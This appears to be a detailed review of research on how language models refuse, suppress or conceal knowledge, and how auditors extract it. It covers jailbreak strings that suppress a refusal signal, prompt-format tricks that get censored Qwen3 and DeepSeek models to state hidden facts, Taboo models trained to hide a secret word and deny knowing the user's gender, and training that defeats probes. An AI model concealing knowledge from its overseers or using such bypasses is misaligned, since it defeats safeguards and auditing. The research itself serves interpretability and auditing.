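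The separation between harmfulness and refusal helps explain some jailbreaks. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues studied a meaningless string of characters that stopped the model from refusing when they added it to a request. The string nearly eliminated the refusal signal, whereas a random string of the same length left it strong. The parts of the model that contribute most to this signal normally draw on the words of the request, but when the string was added, they drew on it instead. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that such strings hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results seem to conflict only if harmfulness and refusal are the same signal. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one model, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that several kinds of jailbreak also lower the refusal signal, while the harmfulness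 signal stays high for some prompts.

A reworded request could therefore succeed either because the model doesn't detect the harm or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. The right fix depends on which. Training on more examples of disguised requests would help a model that misses the harm, while one that answers anyway needs a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *LLM-VA* that the decision to answer and the judgment of safety lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and they adjust the model's weights to align them. *HARC* (2026) uses fine-tuning to couple harmfulness and refusal, both in the prompt and during the response.

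Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal to build a filter called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's internal activity falls into the harmful or harmless group. With a Qwen2 model, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The signal remained after fine-tuning that taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

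Filters that check the answer as well as the request are less sensitive to wording, since a forbidden answer looks much the same however the user asked for it. They can also change test results completely. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version of the model rarely refused, but the safeguards hid this. Anyone can run open models without filters, so their jailbreak rates are a poor guide to what users can get from a commercial product.

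### Ninety questions that Chinese models often answer falsely

Researchers have mostly studied concealment by training models to hide something and then trying to extract it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that these artificial cases may be unusually narrow and easy to detect. They instead studied two Qwen3 models that Alibaba had released, with 32 billion and eight billion weights. These models often give false answers to questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the religious movement Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but they sometimes answer correctly.

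GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics. The larger Qwen3 model answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 100, with refusals counting as 50. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. Because a falsehood scores lower than a refusal, this procedure favours questions the model answers falsely over those it declines.

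To list the correct facts for each question, they had GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship, answer it 20 times. Other software split the answers into single claims and merged duplicates, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked what was left. They kept only facts that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. This produced more than 1,500 facts. One was that Liu Xiaobo, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, was one of the main drafters of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform.

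Each Qwen3 model then answered each of the 90 questions ten times under each condition. Gemini 3 Flash labeled each answer as a refusal or not, scored its overall honesty, and marked each fact on the list as stated, missing or contradicted.

The fact count doesn't penalize an invented detail unless it contradicts something on the list. One answer about the treatment of Liu Xiaobo's relatives gave his wife the wrong name, yet Gemini counted nine correct facts and no contradictions. The answer's honesty score, 20 out of 100, reflected its quality better.

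### How much the format changes the answers

Some of the methods change only the text around the question. A tester can put 16 unrelated questions with correct answers before it, supply the opening words of the reply, or add an instruction to be honest. Another method drops the chat format and presents the question inside an ordinary document, which the model continues. Other methods change the model, either by removing the refusal direction or by fine-tuning on conversations about honesty that are unrelated to China. The table shows the average percentage of the listed facts that an answer included, and the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one of those facts.

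| | 32B: facts stated | 32B: answers with a falsehood | 8B: facts stated | 8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be honest | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Opening words supplied | 52.3% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 48.3% |
| Continuing a document | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| 16 answered questions first | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
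| Refusal direction removed | 61.2% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 82.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% | 3.9% |

For the larger model, the 16 answered questions worked best, raising the share of facts from 44.9% to 72.3%. For the smaller one, fine-tuning on honesty raised the share from 14.1% to 52.3%. We can't calculate from these figures how much knowledge survived censorship, because the comparison is with GPT-4.1 mini rather than the Qwen3 models before censorship. GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the list of facts, so the list favours its answers.

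Removing the refusal direction shows that refusing and denying are partly separate behaviours. In the smaller model, refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the proportion of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. The model apparently gave false answers to some questions it had previously refused. But the same change made the larger model more accurate. Casademunt and colleagues left out questions that the models always refuse, and they expect that removal would have worked much better on those.

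The other methods may work for reasons other than encouraging honesty. The 16 questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but random chat exchanges also improved the answers noticeably. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may have less effect deep into a conversation than on the first question. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and responses, also made the models more truthful. Fine-tuning on the same instructions with answers written by a DeepSeek model did not, so the source of the answers may matter as well as the retraining itself.

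### Where the correct facts come from

None of the methods in the table supplies facts about the sensitive topics, so Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the models already contained them. The best evidence comes from the smaller model. After fine-tuning, the share of facts that it stated more often than it contradicted, across its ten answers to each question, rose from 26.5% to 73.2%. Its training examples came from the larger Qwen3 model, which is also censored, so it can't have picked up the facts from an uncensored model.

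Some of the gain could be guesswork. A model that shifts to a critical tone will mention protests, detentions and foreign criticism, and some of the listed facts are about that general. But a model couldn't guess the date when Falun Gong's founder left China, or the Czechoslovak manifesto that inspired Charter 08. Answer length matters too, because continuing a document produced much longer text than supplying the opening words of a reply did. Longer text has more room for facts but also for errors, and errors became rarer.

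The falsehoods have two possible explanations. Casademunt and colleagues say that developers train these models to suppress what they know. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that training on state-censored text can by itself make a model's output more likely to agree with the state. A model could have learned both the official account of an event and the account that censors remove, and the format of the prompt could determine which one it repeats. The model would then have learned the true account, but that account would not exactly be suppressed.

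The models' behaviour fits either explanation. When they continue a document, they sometimes write both the accurate answer and the official one, and attribute the official one to a censored system. Testing versions of the models from before chat training would help to distinguish the two explanations. If those versions already gave the official account when asked in an ordinary way, the training text would be the more likely cause.

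Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect their own falsehoods by showing each model its earlier answers, presented as another system's work, and asking whether they were accurate. The larger model flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and 8.3% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 89.8% and 6.1% on the same task. This suggests that the larger model retains a good deal of accurate information that its answers leave out. But the instructions mentioned lies, bias and evasion, so the model may have recognised some untruthful answers by their official tone.

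Probes did almost as well as self-classification in the smaller model and worse in the larger one. The researchers trained them on pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. They see the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent the truth of censored statements. But when the task was to tell true statements from false ones on TruthfulQA, the probes scored only 0.606 and 0.527, where 0.5 is chance. The probes may have detected something else about the censored answers, such as their style.

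### Larger models

The most effective format changes also worked on much larger models. The table shows the percentage of facts that each model stated more often than it contradicted, across ten answers to each question.

| | Ordinary chat | Continuing a document | 16 answered questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

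In ordinary chat, all three larger models did worse than the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which reached 68.8%, even though the researchers had chosen questions on which that model had low accuracy. With a change of format, all but one of the larger models' results were above 80%. These models probably know more about the events than the smaller Qwen3 models do and are more strongly censored, but the same simple changes still get around the censorship. Casademunt and colleagues note that no method eliminated false answers entirely.

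### The same questions with the names left in

The experiments by Casademunt and colleagues aren't a direct test of indirect prompts. Most of the questions they print name a person, place or event, such as "What led to Liu Xiaobo being detained in late 2008?" The question also stays the same across methods, which change only the text around it or the model itself.

The researchers expected the models to refuse questions that name a sensitive topic, so they asked GPT-5.2 to use indirect references and euphemisms where possible. A few of the printed questions identify an event only by its date, such as June 4, 1989. But the researchers never compared these with questions that use the name, and they selected questions by how badly the model answered them. The remaining questions therefore can't show whether leaving out a name makes a truthful answer more likely.

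The results show that a change of setting can bring suppressed facts back even when the prompt still includes the name. A forbidden answer to an indirect prompt is therefore not enough to show that the suppression was attached to the name, because the prompt may have worked only by looking unlike the requests in the censorship training. To find out, a tester could ask each question by name and by description, both in ordinary chat and inside a document. If the description helped in ordinary chat but made no difference inside a document, we would have little reason to think that the suppression was attached to the name.

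Wording can change a model's answer even when every prompt names the topic. Willison (2024) describes tests that Leonard Lin ran on Qwen 2, an earlier Alibaba model. Asked about the political status of Taiwan, the model answered that Taiwan had never been a country. Asked simply to talk about Taiwan, it described an entity that had been self-governed since 1949. Lin also found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English for the same questions, which is surprising for censorship aimed mainly at Chinese readers. One possible explanation is that most of the safety training was in English, though the figures don't establish that.

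### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers another place to look for suppressed material. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have censored. The prompts named the topics, so the study did not test indirect prompts either.

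For 12 topics, DeepSeek's service gave neither reasoning nor an answer, returning an error message for four and a blank for eight. The error messages probably came from a filter outside the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues) distinguishes refusal trained into a model from blocking by third parties, and suggests that training alone may not be reliable enough for strict control of information. Companies that run services like WeChat have spent years developing such blocking. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's model gets the effects of its training but not the filter.

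For 72 topics, or 11% of the total, the reasoning contained at least one word from the topic's name, but the answer contained none. Qiu and colleagues found that these answers mostly avoided criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. Topics about the legal system, politics and history were the most affected, while those about technology and the environment were not affected.

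They describe this as a gap between what the model knows and what it chooses to say. The word count is good evidence of suppression, since it shows that the model took up the topic and then dropped it, but it isn't good evidence that the model retained facts. The words came from the prompt, and a model that begins by restating the question will repeat them whether or not it knows anything about the topic.

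The comparison group is also small. None of the 20 topics unrelated to China produced such an answer, but even if the true rate there were also 11%, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing none in 20 topics. A broader measure, the proportion of topic words that carried over from the reasoning to the answer, was lower for the sensitive topics, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.029 for general issues and 0.001 for specific events).

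Qiu and colleagues tried to identify what R1's answers had left out. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, as a prompt and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" were often in V3's reply but missing from R1's. So were "comment", "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion", and the word for "comment" topped the list for both general issues and specific events. We might expect these words in feedback on writing. V3 received a long text with no other instructions, so in many cases it may have reviewed the text instead of answering the original question. Some of the missing words would then come from the method rather than from censorship.

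A better test would look in the reasoning for specific facts that the prompt didn't supply, such as dates, names and death tolls, and check whether they reach the answer. Casademunt and colleagues' list of facts would work for this, but they applied it only to finished answers. They found that letting the Qwen3 models reason first made little difference. The larger model stated 48.3% of the facts with reasoning and 44.9% without, and its honesty score was almost unchanged.

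## Models trained to keep a secret word

Nobody has a complete record of what a commercial chat model has learned, so the researchers who tested the censored Qwen3 models had to take their list of correct facts from another company's model. Other researchers avoid this problem by choosing a secret themselves and training a model to keep it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) named their models after Taboo, a board game in which a player describes a word without saying it.

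### How a model learns a word that its training data never contains

The researchers trained 20 copies of Gemma 2, a Google chat model with nine billion weights, each with a different secret word from a list of 1,000 common nouns. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The secret word never appears in these conversations. If the word is "gold", the hints might mention wedding rings, Olympic champions and alchemists, and the model being trained has to work out what they have in common. It also learns not to confirm a correct guess.

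This is a fair test because there is one right answer, which the researchers know. A request for a hint doesn't contain the word, so a method that finds the word must have got it from the model. The original Gemma, which wasn't trained to keep a secret word, serves as a control.

### Reading a word from a middle layer

One way to look for the word is the logit lens. After its last layer, a language model gets the probabilities for the next token by comparing its list of numbers with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the list from an earlier layer:

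p = softmax(W h)

In this formula, h is the list at that layer, W contains the stored vectors, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The formula omits a rescaling step. Suppose a model uses only two numbers per token and has a vocabulary of three words. The list is (3, 1) at a middle layer and (1, 3) at the last layer.

| Word and its stored vector | Score and probability, middle layer | Score and probability, last layer |
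|---|---|---|
| "gold" (2, 0) | 6, 87% | 2, 2% |
| "ring" (1, 1) | 4, 12% | 4, 12% |
| "metal" (0, 2) | 2, 2% | 6, 87% |

The model writes "metal", but the lens shows "gold" at the middle layer. In the real model whose secret was "smile", that word's probability peaked around layers 30 to 37, often at ordinary words such as "a" and "the". Cywiński and colleagues therefore read layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the whole reply and ignored tokens that appeared in it.

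A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks the list h into recognisable parts. It calculates a much longer list of features, f = ReLU(Ah + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then rebuilds h as Bf + c. Training adjusts A, B, b and c so that the copy is accurate while nearly all the features are zero. The features that aren't zero often correspond to things a person can name, which researchers work out from the text that activates each feature or the words closest to its vector. The autoencoder for layer 32 had about 16,000 features. Feature 9936 corresponds to "smile" and was strongly active throughout a reply that never used the word.

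The table shows how often each method found the secret, either at least once in ten attempts or in a single attempt.

| | At least once in ten | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Opening words of a reply supplied, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
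| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |

Reading the model's internals worked better than asking it for the word, but not as well as listening to its hints.

### Three kinds of secret

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained new Taboo models on "gold", "moon" and "flag", and added two other kinds of secret-keeping model. One, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, learned to follow an instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. The instruction was written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. The other, a version of Gemma 2, was trained on questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender, such as how much iron they need.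 All the answers suited the same gender, but the model also learned to deny knowing the user's gender.

The researchers showed the auditor, a small language model, one exchange and told it what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender. For the instruction, it had five guesses, and GPT-4 scored how close the best one came. Each cell of the table gives the auditor's success rate first on ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, and then on direct demands for the secret, which the models mostly refused.

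| Extra information for the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% / 1.1% | 23.7% / 13.4% | 51.8% / 50.5% |
| Logit lens | 84.0% / 4.1% | 18.5% / 21.4% | 68.2% / 66.2% |
| Words with vectors closest to the activity | 85.1% / 2.8% | 48.8% / 52.2% | 55.7% / 57.9% |
| Descriptions of active features | 62.4% / 1.4% | 19.9% / 26.3% | 85.4% / 87.0% |
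| Reply with its opening words supplied | – / 4.3% | – / 95.9% | – / 95.5% |
| The model's version of the user's next message | – / 7.2% | – / 96.8% | – / 97.7% |

The last method has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where training to keep the secret may not apply. It worked best in all three settings on direct demands. Among the methods that use internal activity, feature descriptions worked best for gender, closest words for the instruction, and the logit lens for the secret word.

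The hidden instruction reveals the least about stored knowledge because it is in the prompt. The original Llama could already decode some Base64, so the model only had to translate its input. For gender, guessing would be right half the time, and how well supplied opening words worked depended heavily on their wording. Ten versions of those words scored between 44.6% and 88.0% in preliminary tests, and the researchers used the best.

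The Taboo model almost never revealed its secret word when asked for it directly. A model can refuse without using the word internally, so the logit lens may not find it at that moment, even though the word is still in the weights. When the researchers supplied the opening words of its answer, the model usually completed them with a wrong word, such as "secret". But when they also asked for the word in another language, it often gave the correct translation. They think training suppressed the English token "gold" but left the concept intact.

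Internal methods looked much better on Taboo in an earlier draft because its models had trained only on material about their secrets, which left unusually obvious traces in their activity. For the final version, Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation. The May models may have had the same problem. The control results are reassuring, though. When the logit lens was applied to the original Gemma instead of the Taboo model, the auditor's success on ordinary requests fell to 19.4%, below the 42.1% it achieved with no extra information.

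### Whether a guess from the hints counts

If an auditor correctly guesses the secret word from the model's hints, this shows that the model has information about the word, because the request for a hint contains none. It doesn't show that the model can produce the word, since the auditor supplied it. With an indirect prompt, by contrast, the user provides the description and the model provides the name.

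A model could learn to talk about wedding rings, medals and alchemy without connecting them to one word. The auditor would then have inferred a connection that the model hadn't learned. This is unlikely for the "gold" model, because the logit lens showed "gold" in several languages and the model could produce translations.

A correct guess is a complete failure if the developer wanted to stop users finding out the word, but not if the developer only wanted the model not to say "gold". Tests of a method such as the logit lens should compare its success rate with the rate from the hints alone. On ordinary requests, the lens raised the rate from 42.1% to 84.0%, so hints could account for up to half of its successes.

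Some newer methods recover only hints of the secret word. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. For the "smile" model, the top results included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis", which could also suggest "camera" or "face". *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tells a model to hide a secret while it writes something unrelated, then tests whether another model can detect the secret's influence by choosing between two options. Success shows that the text carries a trace of the secret, but this test is much easier than naming the secret.

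### Models that read other models

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They insert the activity v at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, scaled to match the activity h already there:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learned from about a million examples of tasks such as predicting the text before or after the activity it received. All the examples came from the original model, so none included activity from a model trained to keep a secret. On direct demands, the oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. It also beat the 7.2% from having the model write the user's message, which overturns the October result for that setting. For the hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, slightly above the best other internal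 method but far below the 96.8% from prompting.

An oracle can recover some facts that aren't in the text the model was reading. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. They gave the oracle activity from a prompt that contained only a person's name, then asked it questions such as what the person's favourite food was. It was right about 14% of the time with open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. But it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it also readily gives wrong answers. Its success rate on Taboo was 21%, so an auditor who didn't already know the word couldn't tell which answers to trust.

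The same difficulty affects *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which divides a model's activity into regions and looks for ones that a Taboo model reaches but the original doesn't. The researchers could pick out the most revealing region only because they knew the secret. An automatic rule found the word in 13 of 21 models, but the rule was counted as successful if the word was among the top four tokens for either of two regions, so an auditor would still have to choose from up to eight candidates.

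Training an oracle on a model that keeps a secret word can make the oracle worse at naming that word. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made 20 Taboo models from Qwen3, using five secret words. In one set of tests, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3 named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still detect the word in the activity of the oracles that failed to name it, so an oracle's failure to report a secret is weak evidence that the secret is absent.

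### What a probe can prove

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activity, but the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something other than what the tester intended. For example, Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the Taboo model was answering an unrelated request. But the probes were trained and tested on activity from the same 20 models, so they could have learned to recognise each model by some other quirk of its fine-tuning. Testing the probes on a newly trained model whose secret word is "gold" would separate these explanations.

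Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general check. They used probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activity of an earlier language model, ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. "Cat" might always be label 17 and "run" always label 4. No language model contains these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define

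selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is much better than the linear probe at memorising but hardly better at the real task, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo's activity represents parts of speech. The comparison can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

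*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which use random labels, are unlike real language because they give a word such as "love" the same label every time, even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels drops sharply when the activity comes from an untrained model, so the score depends on the model as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. Control tasks remain useful as a warning, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy.

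An equivalent control for the Taboo probes would give each of the 20 models a random word as its label. If a probe learned those labels as easily as the real ones, we could conclude little about the secret words from its near-perfect score.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change its activity and see whether its behaviour changes, which control tasks don't do. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran this kind of test on Pythia, a small open model that can recite common software licences. They found a direction in its activity that distinguishes memorised passages from paraphrases, and removed it at one layer. The probe then did much worse at that layer, but the model kept reciting, and the average token became only 5% to 11% less likely. The model apparently could recite without the direction, but later layers partly rebuilt it, so the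 experiment doesn't completely rule out that the model uses it.

### A trace that remains after an edit

Rupa and Andy mainly asked whether such traces survive when a model can no longer recite a text. They trained a tiny model of about 810,000 weights to complete one secret sentence, then edited the small part of the model responsible for recalling it. The probability of the secret fell from 1 to about 0.0001. A probe still distinguished the secret from a control text every time, and one step of training on the secret restored the model's recall.

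Both results are weaker than they sound. According to the paper, a probe that compares a single memorised text with a single control always scores perfectly, because it can learn the words themselves. The retraining used the secret itself, so it could have taught the model the sentence again. In a proper relearning test, which used related text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% over 50 steps.

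A second tiny model, with nine secrets, provides better evidence. The probe was trained on eight secrets and their controls, then tested on the ninth pair, so it couldn't succeed by learning particular words. After an edit with MEMIT, a method for changing stored facts, the model almost never produced the secrets, but the probe still scored 100%. Rupa and Andy also trained the memorising model to imitate one that had no secrets to learn because it had seen the same openings with random endings. The memorising model stopped reciting the secrets, but the probe scored 92.2% on it, compared with at most 66.1% on the model it imitated. The difference suggests that a trace of memorisation remained. The probe can detect that a text was once memorised, but it can't reveal the text to someone who doesn't already have it.

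The results for real models are less clear. The probe's accuracy on Pythia was 92.9% before unlearning and between 85.7% and 92.9% after gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or training to answer "I don't know". But this test used only seven passages, and with randomly shuffled labels, the best of five layers reached 92.9% about one time in 20. An untrained Pythia also showed more than half of the average effect that Rupa and Andy attribute to memorisation, though not in the deeper layers.

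Their method for removing the trace, Probe-Geometry Alignment, trains the model to make memorised and control texts look alike to the probe. If ŵ is the direction the probe reads at a given layer, the training adds a penalty proportional to

(ŵ · [h_memorised − h_control])²

and averages it over layers and pairs of texts. If the two texts differ by (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0), the penalty is 9, whereas penalising the whole difference would give 25. This leaves the model free to keep differences that the probe doesn't read. An ordinary training loss protects its other abilities, and the program recalculates ŵ every 25 steps because the direction moves as the model changes.

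On Pythia, this made the average token of a memorised passage about 26 times less likely, with modest damage to other text. The probe's accuracy at the last layer fell to zero, which means the training had reversed the trace instead of removing it. An auditor could still get the right answers by reversing the probe's answers. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy.

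The method also changed only the activity at the last token of each passage, and probes that averaged over all the tokens still scored up to 97.9%. A second version, trained on those averages, reduced a linear probe to chance in the middle layers. More flexible classifiers still reached 78.9% there, and the score rose back to 92.9% at the last layer.

Rupa and Andy also tested whether secrets added by fine-tuning leave the same trace as text from a model's original training. They taught Pythia a new secret, then tried to detect it with the probe that recognised memorised licences. The probe did no better than chance at almost every layer. Pythia is tiny by current standards, but if larger models behave the same way, methods that succeed on a Taboo model may not find knowledge from original training.

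## How a model can lose a name and keep the concept

A Taboo model trained to hide the word "gold" can hint at gold and translate the word, and an image model that no longer draws a dog when the prompt says "dog" may still draw one from a description. At least four explanations could fit such results, and each implies something different about what suppression did to the concept.

One possibility is a cut route, in which the model has a single representation of the concept that many words can activate, and suppression breaks only the path from the name. Or the model may have one store for what it learned from sentences that begin with the name and others for what it learned from different wordings, and suppression damages only the first. A third possibility is steering, in which the model still retrieves the concept when a prompt names it, but a later step turns the output into a refusal,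 a falsehood or an unrelated picture. A fourth is reconstruction, in which the model has lost the concept, or never learned it, and works it out from related facts.

| | Indirect prompts | Relearning tests | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut route | Descriptions work about as well as before | A few facts repair the name, and other facts about the same thing return | Find the concept after a description but not after the name |
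| Separate stores | A wording works unless suppression covered it | Restoring one fact or wording does little for others | Find the concept after a description but not after the name |
| Steering | Descriptions work if the name triggers the steering, and fail if the answer itself does | Recovery is fast and may spread to unrelated subjects | Find the concept even after the name |
| Reconstruction | Success depends on how much the prompt and related facts reveal | Recovery is no faster than in a model that never learned the concept | Find only what such a model could also work out |

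A tester can hardly distinguish a cut route from separate stores with prompts and probes, but might be able to with retraining. Suppose a model has unlearned ten facts about an invented author, and the tester retrains it on eight of them and asks about the other two. Both should return if unlearning cut a single route from the author's name, because retraining would repair that route, but they should stay lost if each fact had its own store. The steering explanation also predicts that they return, so the tester would also need a probe to check whether the model's activity already contained the facts before retraining.

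Two models can also behave identically for different reasons. A LessWrong post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, describes a model that had the same outputs as others but relearned the missing ability slowly. The post attributes this to the model never having built the internal structure behind the ability.

### How a language model recalls a fact

Much of the research on recall uses prompts that name a subject and leave one of its attributes to be filled in, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Work by Meng and colleagues and by Geva and colleagues suggests that the model completes these prompts in two stages. Its early and middle layers gather information about the subject in the activity at the subject's tokens, especially the last one. Later layers then extract the attribute that the rest of the prompt specifies, in this case Seattle.

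Meng and colleagues located facts with a method called causal tracing, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe and test. The program first runs the prompt normally, and in one example the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. It then adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability to 0.1%. Finally, it repeats the noisy run but copies in some activity v from the normal run, taken from one token at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the probability that this restores:

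p(o | s_noise, r, v) − p(o | s_noise, r)

Here, o is the correct answer, s_noise is the noisy subject, and r is the rest of the prompt. A large effect means v carries information about the answer.

Suppression could act at either stage. If it stops the model from gathering information about the subject, it is a cut route, and if it interferes later, it is closer to steering. But these prompts all name the subject, so the experiments can't show how a model gets from a description to a concept.

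Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact in the layer where tracing finds it doesn't make the edit work better. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. They then used ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues, to replace each fact with a falsehood at one of nine layers. They scored each edit by the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was slightly negative (−0.13).

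The weak correlation is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. More importantly, the high scores mean that ROME could override a fact from almost any layer, whether or not tracing had found the fact there. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an edit reached the stored fact. Hase and colleagues also tried other edits, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most useful for an edit that closely imitated the tracing procedure, but even there the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results.

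The usual tests of such edits also wouldn't show whether a concept returns when a prompt describes it without naming it. Researchers check whether an edit carries over to new wordings by rephrasing the rest of the prompt while keeping the subject's exact name.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* provides some evidence that unlearning can cut the route from a name to its concept. It measures how much each word in a question contributes to the answer. When models still answered questions about recent news correctly after unlearning, they relied on much the same key words as before in 69.6% of cases, averaged over six unlearning methods, compared with 35.4% when they answered wrongly. For questions on hazardous biology, the gap was much smaller, at 24.3% against 18.0%.

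The paper concludes that unlearning disrupts the link between key words and the right answer. But the comparison partly guarantees this result, because the method looks for the words that support whatever answer the model gives. A wrong answer may depend on different words than a right one, whatever caused the mistake. The key words also include ordinary ones, such as "rise" and "Scotland" in a question about nurses' pay, so any disruption isn't limited to names.

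### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

Most language models learn to predict later text from earlier text, which can make a fact easier to recall when the prompt gives one part of it than when it gives the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to complete "B is A".

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities and gave each a description, such as being the director of a particular film. For 30 of them, the training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of" the film. For another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. A further group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all these sentences,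 then asked it new questions about the people whose facts had appeared in only one order.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description first | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, and a description is harder to match exactly than a name. A model could have scored zero despite partial knowledge, if training had made the right name more likely without making it the top answer. Berglund and colleagues checked for this in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, and none gave the right name a significantly higher probability than a random one.

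The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This comparison is less convincing because the researchers used only the parents that GPT-4 had already named. They also couldn't check how often its training data mentioned each pair in each order.

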